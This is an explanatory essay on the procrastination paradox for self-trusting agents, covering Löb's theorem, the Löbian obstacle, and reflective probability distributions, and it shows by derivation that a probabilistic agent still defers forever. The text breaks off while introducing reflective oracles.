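# Does reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs stop an agent from deferring forever?

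## What is endless deferral, and why were probabilities expected to help?

Endless deferral, usually called the procrastination paradox, is a reasoning failure in an agent that acts over many time steps and trusts its own later reasoning. At each step the agent can do a task or leave it for later, and it has what looks like a good argument for leaving it. It follows that argument every time, so it never does the task. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2013 technical note for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the mathematics of self-improving AI. His agents acted only on formal proofs. Real reasoners mostly work with degrees of confidence, and a result from the same year suggested that such reasoners might avoid the underlying difficulty.

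### The button problem

The usual example is very simple. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), describe an agent that wants somebody to press a certain button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its source code stays as it is, and the next day it faces exactly the same choice. Call the agent as it is on one day a *stage*, and the stages that come after it its *successors*. Today's stage can now reason like this:

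1. Suppose today's stage does nothing. Tomorrow's stage will run the same code in the same situation.
2. Tomorrow's stage will either press the button or hold off.
3. It will hold off only if it has found a good argument that some later stage will press.
4. Tomorrow's stage reasons as well as today's does, so if it has found such an argument, the conclusion is true.
5. Either way, some stage will press the button. There is no need to press it today.

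The argument does not depend on which day it is. Every later stage can go through the same five lines, so none of them presses the button.

Lines 2 and 3 only describe how the agent works. The argument depends on line 4. Once a stage accepts it, no single stage makes a visible mistake, yet the sequence as a whole is wrong. An outside observer can see that each stage bases its confidence on the next stage's confidence, and never on an actual press.

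The argument also requires an *open-ended goal*, one with no deadline. If the button stopped working after day 100, the stage on day 100 could not rely on a later one, so it would press, and the ninety-nine stages before it would have been right to wait. Without a deadline, no stage is ever forced to act. The failure also never shows on any particular day, because even a million idle days would not disprove the claim that a later stage will press.

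The button problem is worth taking seriously, even though machines with deadlines avoid it, because it tests a kind of trust that a self-improving agent seems to need. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an agent cannot work out in advance everything a smarter successor would do, since otherwise the successor would not be smarter. The agent therefore has to judge its successor in general terms, and the natural judgement is that the successor reasons in a similar way, "and my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well." An agent that gives up this inference, which is line 4, escapes the button problem but loses its most obvious reason for approving any successor.

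### The version with proofs

Logicians need a precise stand-in for "good argument" to test whether line 4 can hold, and formal proof is the clearest one available. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a *theory* as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, which in practice means some axioms and everything that follows from them. A *proof* is a machine-checkable, finite chain of steps from the axioms to a sentence. Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC is the standard theory of sets, strong enough for nearly all of mathematics.

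A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement. A consistent theory can prove the false sentence "on some day a stage presses the button", because however many idle days one checks, infinitely many remain. An agent using such a theory could therefore wait forever without ever deriving a contradiction.

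Fallenstein and Soares build an agent with a fallback action and a component that may suggest a different action, provided that it also supplies a proof that the suggestion is at least as good as the fallback. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid. In the button problem, the fallback is to press, which has utility 1, and waiting has whatever utility tomorrow's identical stage obtains. Suppose the agent's theory contains, for every sentence A, the axiom "if my successor's theory proves A, then A". There is then a short proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Tomorrow's stage either presses, which gives utility 1, or does something that it has proved to be at least as good as pressing, and by the axiom, what it has proved is true. So the agent waits, and every later stage waits for the same reason.

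When the successor uses the same theory as the agent, this axiom has a worse defect than idleness. It makes the theory inconsistent, because it implies that everything the theory proves is true. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent theory can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can already prove A. When A is 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including, as Fallenstein and Soares point out, that the fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies.

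The axiom therefore has to be dropped, which has an awkward consequence. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to look for proofs in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows that A is provable but cannot conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

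A simple fix is to let the machine act on "A is provable" whenever it would act on A. Weaver shows that this fails when the machine knows only that either A is true or A is provable, because it may be unable to establish either one separately. The button argument has this form, since tomorrow's stage will either press the button or have a proof that a later stage will.

An agent that reasons in plain ZFC has no such axiom, so the proof in favour of waiting fails, no valid suggestion arrives, and the agent presses the button by default. It does the right thing, but hardly for a good reason, because the missing axiom also stops it from approving harmless changes to itself, or even a successor that works exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this inability the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares remark that one can see the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves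 the procrastination paradox", and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Several attempts to avoid the obstacle within logic confirm the warning. One is to stack theories, starting from ZFC, so that each new theory includes the claim that the one below it is sound. An agent that begins seven levels up can approve a successor six levels up, and so on down. After seven rewrites, the agent uses plain ZFC and can't approve another successor this way. That is enough for the button, because the agent at the bottom level presses it, but not for an agent that is meant to keep improving.

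Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the soundness of the next. The theories are consistent but unsound, as Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. The button problem shows why. If the first stage uses the first theory, the second stage uses the second, and so on, every stage can prove that a later one will press the button, but none does. Every theory in the sequence has therefore proved something false.

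Fallenstein's own sequence, worked out with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, does consist of sound theories, but each theory proves only that the next is consistent. That is enough for a goal such as "the world is not destroyed", because any failure would be visible on some particular day, but not for "some stage eventually presses the button", because no single day would reveal that the button is never pressed. Logicians still study such sequences for their own sake. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) examines how simply one can define a sequence of theories in which each proves a strengthened form of consistency for the next, and finds that the answer depends partly on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic.

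### Why probabilities looked promising

Very little reasoning consists of proofs, and an agent thinking about its successors would have few proofs to rely on. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate its position with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe somebody who does not know which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knew the machine would also know where the ball comes out. A real reasoner might have the complete blueprint and still be unable to tell, because the machine is too complicated to trace. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows is called *logical uncertainty*. An agent that has its successor's source code but cannot run it in advance faces the same problem, and the natural approach is to assign probabilities to sentences about what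 the code will do.

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem would not carry over to probabilities, because confidence, unlike proof, weakens when it is repeated or combined. If a theory proves A, it also proves that it proves A, and if it proves both A and "A implies B", it proves B. Neither step holds in general when "proves" is replaced with "gives a probability of at least 0.9". If A and "A implies B" each have a probability of 0.9, B is guaranteed a probability of only 0.8. And a reasoner that gives A a probability of 0.9 cannot in general be certain that this probability is at least 0.9. It can be certain only that the probability is above 0.9 minus some margin, which can be arbitrarily small but never zero. This margin allows a probability distribution to describe itself without contradiction.

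That margin is enough to break Löb's argument. The classical proof builds a sentence that says, in effect, "if this sentence is provable, then Q", shows that the sentence is provable, and concludes Q. In the probabilistic version, the sentence reads "if this sentence has probability at least 0.9, then Q". The derivation loses a little confidence along the way, so its conclusion holds only when the probability is slightly *above* 0.9. This falls short of proving the original sentence, so Q does not follow.

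The conclusion of a failed proof may still be true, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. It uses a reasoner that knows its probabilities for a sentence and for its negation add up to 1. The reasoner can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can also prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability below 0.1. It can then prove the sentence "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the reasoner would now have to accept 0 = 1, but nothing forces it to. The matching sentence for proofs, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", is a statement of consistency, which a consistent theory of this kind can never prove about itself.

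Sources differ on how much this achieves. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a later post, concludes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. Some attractive results about cooperation between proof-based agents depend on Löb's theorem, and the post counts losing them as a drawback. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) repeats Armstrong's point but adds that he did not prove that any probabilistic agent actually trusts its successors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the obstacle among the formal limits on self-improving systems and describes probabilistic self-description as only a partial solution.

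The guarded reading seems right. Armstrong's observation removes a theorem that ruled out a certain kind of trust, but it doesn't establish that trust. It also doesn't directly address whether the agent presses the button. The five-line argument depends on the trust itself, which is line 4, and not on Löb's theorem. The ZFC agent pressed the button only because Löb's theorem prevented it from having that trust. If probabilities restore the trust, they could well restore the deferral too.

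Two constructions make this idea precise. The earlier one, which Armstrong already had in mind when he wrote, is the *reflective distribution* that Christiano and co-authors introduced in 2013. It assigns probabilities to sentences in a way that obeys the laws of probability and is accurate about its own values to within any chosen margin of error. The post that announced it, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, cautioned that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle, because nobody yet had a computable version or a worked example of an agent using one to modify itself. The later construction, the *logical inductor*, is computable. It produces a new set of beliefs about mathematics every day, and these improve over time in the sense that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against them.

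We can ask two separate things of either construction. The first is that an agent trust its successors. Demski and colleagues say that an earlier stage trusts a later one if, given the chance to modify it, the earlier stage would not prefer to. The second is that some stage presses the button. Each of the agents above meets only one of these requirements, since the ZFC agent presses the button but cannot trust its successors, while the agent with the extra axiom trusts its successors but never presses. For this reason *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems drawn up after a MIRI workshop, treats the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox as a pair of test cases. It calls even the proposals that pass both "by no means satisfactory". Fallenstein soon found that the reflective distribution runs into the paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based agents do.

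## How can a probability distribution describe itself without contradiction?

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed the reflective distribution. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents it as a loophole in a theorem about truth that Alfred Tarski published in 1936.

### Tarski's theorem

A theory of arithmetic can express claims about its own sentences as claims about numbers, because we can give every sentence φ a code number, written 'φ'. The *diagonal lemma* shows that for any property that the language can express, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves "G holds if and only if 'G' has the property". G is in effect self-referential, since it is equivalent to the claim that G itself has the property.

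Suppose the language could express truth with a formula True, where True('φ') holds exactly when φ does. Applying the lemma to the property of *not* being true yields the liar sentence G, which holds exactly when True('G') fails. But True('G') holds exactly when G does, so G holds exactly when it fails. Tarski concluded from this contradiction that no such formula exists. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states the theorem in its modern form, which covers every structure that satisfies the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

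The most popular response is to discuss truth in a second, richer language, which has a truth predicate for the first language but none for itself. Another is to accept that the liar sentence is neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found the second response unsatisfying because languages that allow undefined sentences offer no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and because many interesting sentences besides deliberate paradoxes turn out to be undefined in work on self-reference. They proposed instead to give every sentence a probability and to include a symbol for that probability in the language.

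### Coherent distributions

Fix a consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, and let ℙ assign a number to every sentence. For these numbers to count as probabilities, they have to respect what T proves. *Logical Induction* (2016) lists three conditions that are enough, and credits the result to Haim Gaifman (1964):

- If T proves φ, then ℙ(φ) = 1.
- If T proves that φ is false, then ℙ(φ) = 0.
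- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then ℙ(φ or ψ) = ℙ(φ) + ℙ(ψ).

An assignment that meets these conditions is a *coherent distribution*. Gaifman showed that each one corresponds to a probability measure over the *completions* of T, which are the consistent theories that extend T and settle every sentence. The number ℙ(φ) is the total weight of the completions that contain φ. The measure can be pictured as a random process that goes through all the sentences in order, skipping any that T and the earlier choices already settle. For each of the others, the process adds either the sentence or its negation by tossing a coin weighted by the sentence's probability given the earlier choices. The finished theory contains φ with probability ℙ(φ).

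Coherence is a very strong requirement. Peano arithmetic proves what every halting program outputs, so a coherent distribution must give probability 1 to the correct output, however long the program takes to run (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016, *Inductive Coherence*). A coherent reasoner with the blueprint of a Rube Goldberg machine would already know which chute the ball comes out of. It can be unsure only about sentences that T neither proves nor refutes. Coherent distributions are therefore an idealisation and do not model the logical uncertainty that made probabilities attractive, but they do allow a clean test of whether self-description is possible at all.

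### The outer reflection principle

We now add a new symbol P to the language to stand for the distribution's own probabilities. The expression P('φ') inside the language is meant to refer to ℙ(φ), the actual number that the distribution gives to φ, but coherence alone doesn't guarantee that it does. A coherent ℙ can give probability 1 to both φ and the sentence "P('φ') = 0", because T doesn't constrain which function P is.

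The obvious remedy, requiring ℙ to give probability 1 to every true statement about its own values, fails because of a version of the liar paradox. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If ℙ(G) is below 1, then "P('G') < 1" is true and gets probability 1, so G must also get probability 1, which is a contradiction. If ℙ(G) is 1, then "P('G') = 1" is true and gets probability 1, so G must get probability 0, which is also a contradiction.

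Even a small amount of exactness leads to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds one rule to a minimal set of axioms for a probability predicate: if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The same liar sentence makes the axioms and this rule inconsistent.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore weakened the demand slightly. Their *outer reflection principle* covers every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b:

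> If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Both inequalities are strict. The numbers a and b may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, which lets the principle apply to sentences whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. If ℙ(φ) = 1, then ℙ gives probability 1 to "P('φ') > 0.99", to "P('φ') > 0.999", and so on. The sentence φ may itself contain the symbol P. This matters because if the principle covered only sentences of the original language, we could satisfy it trivially by taking a single completion and giving every sentence in it probability 1 and every other sentence 0.

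The contrapositive of the principle guarantees accuracy. Suppose ℙ gives positive probability to "P('φ') ≥ a". Then ℙ(φ) is at least a, because if it were below a, ℙ would give probability 1 to "P('φ') < a" and probability 0 to "P('φ') ≥ a". So ℙ gives probability 1 to every true strict inequality about its own values, and any non-strict inequality to which it gives positive probability is true. It lacks the same certainty about exact equalities. Programmers work under a similar restriction, since they avoid testing whether two computed decimals are exactly equal.

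### The liar under the principle

The probabilistic liar is a sentence G to the effect that its own probability is below p, where p is a rational number strictly between 0 and 1. Formally, G is equivalent to "P('G') < p".

1. Suppose ℙ(G) is below p. By the reflection principle, ℙ gives probability 1 to "P('G') < p". That is equivalent to G, so ℙ(G) = 1, which is not below p.
2. Suppose ℙ(G) is above p. Then ℙ gives probability 1 to "P('G') > p". That contradicts G, so ℙ(G) = 0, which is not above p.
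3. The only value left is ℙ(G) = p.

If the probability of G is exactly p, then G is false, because its probability is not below p. This would force ℙ to give G probability 0 only if ℙ gave probability 1 to "P('G') ≥ p", and the principle doesn't require that. It requires only that ℙ give probability 1 to the statement that P('G') lies between p − ε and p + ε, for each positive ε. Together, those statements leave open whether P('G') is slightly below p.

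With p = 0.3, the distribution assigns probability 0.3 to P('G') being a tiny bit below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to it being exactly 0.3 or a tiny bit above. It assigns probability 1 to P('G') exceeding 0.2999. The only uncertainty is how P('G') compares with 0.3 itself, which is the comparison G is about.

When p = 1, G is equivalent to "P('G') < 1", the sentence that ruled out exact self-knowledge. If ℙ(G) were below 1, the first step above would make it 1, so ℙ(G) = 1. But then ℙ also gives probability 1 to the equivalent statement that G's probability is below 1, even though it is 1.

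That certainty is mistaken, but it causes no contradiction because the error is smaller than any margin the distribution can detect. ℙ is also certain that P('G') is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every other fraction below 1. No real number is below 1 and above all of those fractions, but any finite number of the statements can be true together, so no proof derives a contradiction from them. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that, as a result, a reflective distribution puts all its weight on completions that describe *non-standard* numbers, a larger number system with room between 1 and all the ordinary fractions below it.

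The same margin also stops Löb's argument, as Armstrong observed, with another odd consequence. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 blog post, considers a sentence L equivalent to "if L has positive probability, then 'Santa Claus exists' has probability 1". If ℙ(L) were positive, the reflection principle would force "Santa Claus exists" to have probability 1. So if "Santa Claus exists" has a probability below 1, L has probability 0, even though L is then true of ℙ. The principle allows this because it makes ℙ certain only of strict conditions, and L states a non-strict one.

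The principle also leaves some values undetermined. Consider a *truth-teller*, a sentence H equivalent to "P('H') > 0.5". If its probability is above 0.5, it must be 1, and if it is below 0.5, it must be 0, but the principle allows any of 0, 0.5 and 1. Unlike with the liar, an extreme value here supports itself. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* tries to settle such cases with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, but the proof fails.

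### Why such a distribution exists

The liar sentence has a consistent probability, but the principle imposes infinitely many constraints at once, and those for different sentences might conflict. The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that all of them can be satisfied together.

Treat each assignment of probabilities as a point with one coordinate for every sentence, each coordinate being a number from 0 to 1. Let A be the set of points that are coherent distributions over T. Three facts about A matter:

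- It has at least one member. T is consistent, so it has a completion, and the assignment that gives 1 to every sentence in that completion and 0 to every other sentence is coherent.
- It is *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two coherent distributions is coherent.
- It is *compact*, which means here that any infinite sequence of coherent distributions has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to another coherent distribution.

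The map f sends each distribution ℙ in A to the set f(ℙ) of all coherent distributions that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P('φ') < b" about ℙ's values. These distributions describe ℙ correctly under the name P, but they need not resemble ℙ. A reflective distribution describes *itself* correctly, so the task is to find a ℙ that belongs to f(ℙ).

An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a ℙ if f meets three conditions. The first is that f(ℙ) is never empty. To show this, take any structure in which T holds and let the symbol P refer to the function ℙ. T was formulated before P was added and doesn't mention it, so T still holds, and so does everything on the list. The set of all sentences true in this structure gives one member of f(ℙ).

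The second condition is that f(ℙ) is convex. This holds because if two distributions both assign probability 1 to every statement on the list, any average of them does too. The liar with p = 0.3 shows why the theorem requires convexity.

| Value of ℙ(G) | What the list implies about P('G') | Values that members of f(ℙ) can give G |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | It is below 0.3 | Only 1 |
| Exactly 0.3 | It is within every positive margin of 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
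| Above 0.3 | It is above 0.3 | Only 0 |

If f gave a single value for G, that value would jump from 1 to 0 as ℙ(G) passed 0.3, so the output would never equal the input. But when ℙ(G) is exactly 0.3, the list doesn't determine whether G is true, so f can output either 0 or 1. Because the set of possible outputs is convex, it also contains every value between them, including 0.3, which equals the input.

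The third condition is that f has a *closed graph*, which means that if distributions ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … converge to ℙ, and distributions ℚ₁, ℚ₂, …, each of which describes the corresponding ℙₙ correctly, converge to ℚ, then ℚ describes ℙ correctly. This holds because if ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does ℙₙ(φ) for all large enough n. For those n, ℚₙ gives probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b", and so does the limit ℚ. With non-strict inequalities this argument would fail, because ℙ(φ) could equal a while every ℙₙ(φ) was slightly below it. The proof therefore needs the strict inequalities for more than handling one awkward sentence.

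### What the proof does not provide

Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it. Coherence causes some of this difficulty even without reflection. Suppose a program could compute a coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic to any desired accuracy. We could run it on any sentence until the estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. The estimate would always rule out 0 for a provable sentence and 1 for a refutable one, so the program would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. A known theorem shows that no program can do this.

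The best one can hope for is a little weaker. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes a reflective distribution that a machine could compute if it had an oracle that identifies which programs halt. Equivalently, an ordinary program could output a series of guesses that converge to the distribution's probabilities, though it could never compute how close the guesses were. The distribution describes itself through the formula that defines it, so it needs no extra symbol P.

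That creates a new problem, because T might now prove something about the formula that contradicts the list of reflection statements, and f(ℙ) could then be empty. To prevent this, the definition starts with a search for a proof in T that the distribution does *not* behave in some particular finite way. If the search succeeds, the distribution behaves in exactly that way. A consistent T therefore contains no such proof, so the fixed-point argument works. The drawback, acknowledged in the post, is that T can then prove very little about the distribution, while an agent would want to reason about its own beliefs in more detail.

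This result requires the non-standard numbers. A distribution that gave weight only to the ordinary numbers would have to give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. A formula that defined this distribution would also define arithmetical truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves a similar limit for probabilities whose quantifiers range over exactly the ordinary numbers.

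The more important limitation for an agent is that mathematicians state and prove the outer reflection principle from outside ℙ. ℙ gives probability 1 to each true statement "a < P('φ') < b" separately, but it doesn't follow that ℙ gives any credence to the general claim that P always obeys the principle. In fact, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that ℙ must give probability 0 to one natural version of that claim combined with its own coherence. An agent that uses ℙ to think about its successors has only the contents of ℙ to go on, so it can't use the theorem that its successors' probabilities are accurate.

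### Ranges instead of margins

Philosophers encountered the same conflict outside the study of self-modifying machines. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) begins with the conflict between the laws of probability and *introspection*, the principle that one is certain of one's own probabilities. Avoiding it by banning self-referential sentences is difficult because ordinary speech produces them by accident. Suppose Smith, who is running for prime minister, says they have little confidence in any statement that the eventual winner makes that day. If Smith wins, the remark refers to itself.

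Campbell-Moore's solution adapts a theory of truth that Saul Kripke published in 1975. It starts with a set of possible worlds, each equipped with probabilities for which world is the actual one. At first no sentence is classed as true or false. The first round evaluates the sentences that mention neither truth nor probability, the second evaluates sentences about the probabilities of those, and so on. For example, suppose somebody draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and tells an agent only that it is not yellow. The first round determines in which worlds the ball is blue. The second determines that the agent gives blue a probability of 1/2, and the third that the agent is certain of giving it 1/2. Later rounds never change earlier classifications, so the process eventually reaches a point where another round changes nothing.

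Some sentences are never settled as true or false in some worlds, so their probability is a range. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and a sentence is true in one, false in another, and undecided in the third. Its probability is definitely at least 0.3 and below 0.7, but whether it reaches 0.5 is undecided. The probability of the classical liar sentence is the full range from 0 to 1.

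On this account, introspection is consistent when stated with the truth predicate: if it is *true* that φ has probability at least a, then it is certain that φ has probability at least a. The construction also avoids a defect Campbell-Moore identifies in the reflective distribution, which can assign probability 1 to some number having a property but probability 0 to any number on a given finite list having it. However, the construction does not obey all the laws of probability. It gives "either the liar is true or it isn't" a lower probability of 0, while any coherent distribution would give it probability 1.

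For most sentences that people care about, the two approaches agree, and exact introspection is the more natural of the two ideals. The button problem is an exception, because whether today's stage presses depends on its probability that a later stage will press. That probability depends on the later stages' probabilities about stages later still, and the chain never reaches anything that settles the question. If Kripke's process started with no verdicts, it would never reach one, and the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has to compare a probability with a threshold can't use that range, but it can use the single number that the reflective distribution always gives.

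## Does an agent with a reflective distribution ever press the button?

The agent never presses the button if each stage presses only when it isn't confident enough that a later stage will. Benja Fallenstein found this in 2014, a year after Christiano and his co-authors introduced the reflective distribution, and reported it in *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes as a brief technical report. The paradox arises "in almost the same form" as it does for proof-based agents, which Fallenstein and Soares cite as evidence that self-reference causes trouble outside formal proof. Yudkowsky had used the same informal argument in 2013 against another attempt to avoid the obstacle.

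### Deriving the deferral

A short derivation from coherence and the outer reflection principle alone shows why the agent waits. Its steps may differ from those in Fallenstein's proof.

Number the days 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let every stage use the same reflective distribution ℙ over a theory T. Write B(n) for the sentence "some stage presses on day n or later". Choose a threshold θ, a rational number above 0 and no greater than 1. Each stage follows this rule:

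> Stage n presses exactly when P('B(n+1)') < θ.

The rule is partly circular, because whether stage n presses depends on the probability of B(n+1), a claim about later stages that follow the same rule. The diagonal lemma makes such a definition possible by supplying a formula Press(n) for which T already proves the rule, for every n. T therefore needs no new axiom about P, which matters because the existence proof for reflective distributions assumed that T doesn't mention P.

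Now suppose that some stage is in doubt:

1. On some day n, ℙ(B(n+1)) is below θ.
2. A press on day n+2 or later is also a press on day n+1 or later, so T proves that B(n+2) implies B(n+1). A coherent distribution never gives a sentence a higher probability than something the sentence implies. So ℙ(B(n+2)) is below θ as well.
3. By the outer reflection principle, ℙ gives probability 1 to "P('B(n+2)') < θ".
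4. That is exactly the condition under which stage n+1 presses, and T proves as much. So ℙ gives probability 1 to stage n+1 pressing.
5. If stage n+1 presses, B(n+1) is true. So ℙ(B(n+1)) = 1, which is not below θ and contradicts line 1.

Hence ℙ(B(n+1)) is at least θ on every day, which is high enough for each stage to wait. No stage ever presses the button, so B(n) is false for every n, although ℙ gives it a probability of at least θ.

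The agent cannot consistently doubt that a later stage will press the button. If today's stage doubted it, tomorrow's stage would have to be just as doubtful, because both use the same distribution. Today's stage would know this, and would know that a doubtful stage presses, so it would have no reason to doubt. Being confident that a later stage will press leads to no such contradiction.

### Two thresholds

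Suppose θ = 0.95 and the stage on day 1 gives B(2) a probability of 0.6. Then B(3) has a probability of at most 0.6, and ℙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability is below 0.95. It therefore also assigns probability 1 to stage 2 pressing, so B(2) must have a probability of 1, which contradicts the 0.6. Any other starting value below 0.95 leads to the same contradiction. The probability must therefore be between 0.95 and 1, so the agent is at least 95% confident every day that a later stage will press.

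An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would use a threshold of 0.95 if pressing the button slightly reduced its utility. Suppose a press at any time is worth 1, but the stage that presses loses 0.05. Pressing today is then worth 0.95, and waiting is worth the probability that some later stage presses. The agent waits forever to avoid losing 0.05, so the button is never pressed and the agent gets 0.

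Raising the threshold to θ = 1 doesn't help. A stage then presses unless the probability of a later press is exactly 1, but that probability is exactly 1 every day, so the agent waits forever. The reflective distribution's information about its own values is accurate only to within a margin, but this margin leaves no doubt about a later press. Suppose ℙ(B(2)) were 0.999999. Then ℙ(B(3)) would be no higher, so ℙ would assign probability 1 to ℙ(B(3)) being below 1, and therefore to stage 2 pressing. That would make ℙ(B(2)) equal to 1, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to every ℙ(B(n+1)).

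The margin affects what ℙ predicts about a single stage. If θ = 0.95 and ℙ(B(n+1)) = 0.98, then ℙ is certain that P('B(n+1)') is above 0.95, so it correctly predicts that stage n waits. If θ = 1, the margin leaves open whether P('B(n+1)') is slightly below 1, in which case stage n would press. Some reflective distributions are certain, for every n, that stage n presses, even though no stage does. Each of these predictions is wrong in the same way as the certainty about the liar sentence with p = 1, and causes no contradiction for the same reason.

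### What the derivation assumes

The argument is short enough to list everything it needs:

- *Coherence*, but only the part used in lines 2, 4 and 5, which is that a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it.
- *Outer reflection*, for sentences of the form B(n+2) and in one direction: if the probability is below θ, then ℙ is certain that it is.
- *Known successors.* T proves how each later stage decides. If today's stage were unsure of tomorrow's code, it could not go from "tomorrow's stage is in doubt" to "tomorrow's stage presses".
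- *One distribution for all stages.* Tomorrow's stage has the same probabilities as today's. It has learned nothing overnight and has not thought any further.
- *A threshold that never falls.* The derivation still works if later stages have higher thresholds, because a probability below today's threshold is then below tomorrow's too.
- *No last day.* Every stage has a successor.

Each of the last two assumptions is needed. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 on day 1 and 0.5 from day 2 onwards. Then ℙ(B(2)) can be 0.7. Stage 1 presses because 0.7 is below its threshold, while the later stages wait because 0.7 is above theirs. The contradiction does not arise, because a probability of 0.7 no longer implies that stage 2 presses. A high threshold followed by low ones can thus get the button pressed once, although the stages with low thresholds still wait forever.

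If day 100 is the last day, T refutes B(101), so ℙ(B(101)) = 0 and the agent presses the button at stage 100. Line 4 then produces no contradiction, because it would need a stage 101, which doesn't exist.

Löb's theorem is not on the list, as expected given Armstrong's observation that it fails for probabilities. More surprisingly, the list includes no assumption of trust. In the informal argument for waiting, a stage infers from its successor's confidence that the successor is right. The derivation does not use that inference. It uses the outer reflection principle as an external constraint on which numbers ℙ can assign.

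This goes against what the results for proof-based agents suggested. The agent that reasoned in plain ZFC pressed the button because it could not trust its successors. The reflective distribution also lacks a general belief in its own accuracy, but its agent still waits. The agent therefore has the drawback of trust and only part of the benefit, because without that belief it cannot approve successors in general.

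### Why better foresight would not help

No distribution could accurately forecast agents that follow this rule, so we can't fix the deferral by replacing the mistaken prediction that somebody will press with an accurate one. Even if every stage knew the future, the stages could not all follow the rule of pressing exactly when no later stage will.

- If some stage presses, no later stage does. But then the very next stage also has no press after it, so it must press, which is a contradiction.
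- If no stage presses, then every stage has no press after it, so all of them must press. That is a contradiction too.

If there is no last day, no pattern of pressing and waiting fits the rule. The rule is then incompatible with perfect foresight, so any probabilities that the stages can consistently use must mislead at least some of them. With a last day, exactly one pattern fits, in which only the last stage presses.

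The stages might all be too doubtful that a later stage will press the button, in which case every one of them would press it. That would be wasteful if pressing had a downside, but the button would get pressed. Or they might all be too confident, in which case none of them would press it. The outer reflection principle rules out the harmless mistake of too much doubt, because a stage that knows tomorrow's stage will be doubtful also knows that tomorrow's stage will press, but it leaves the harmful mistake of too much confidence possible.

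### Programs that predict each other

A reflective distribution assigns probabilities to sentences, and turning it into an agent that runs takes some work. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) moved the idea into the theory of computation, where agents are programs, in order to study games. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation finishes. Even if each could somehow predict the other, no pair of choices would be stable, because the losing player could always win by switching.

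A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that tells whether any ordinary program eventually stops, does not solve the problem. It lets a player predict ordinary programs, but the opponent has the oracle as well and so is no longer an ordinary program. What the players need is a device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. A *reflective oracle* O takes a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and call O, and it has to halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The oracle answers as follows:

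- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, O answers 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, O may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

Separate calls are independent, even when a program repeats the same question.

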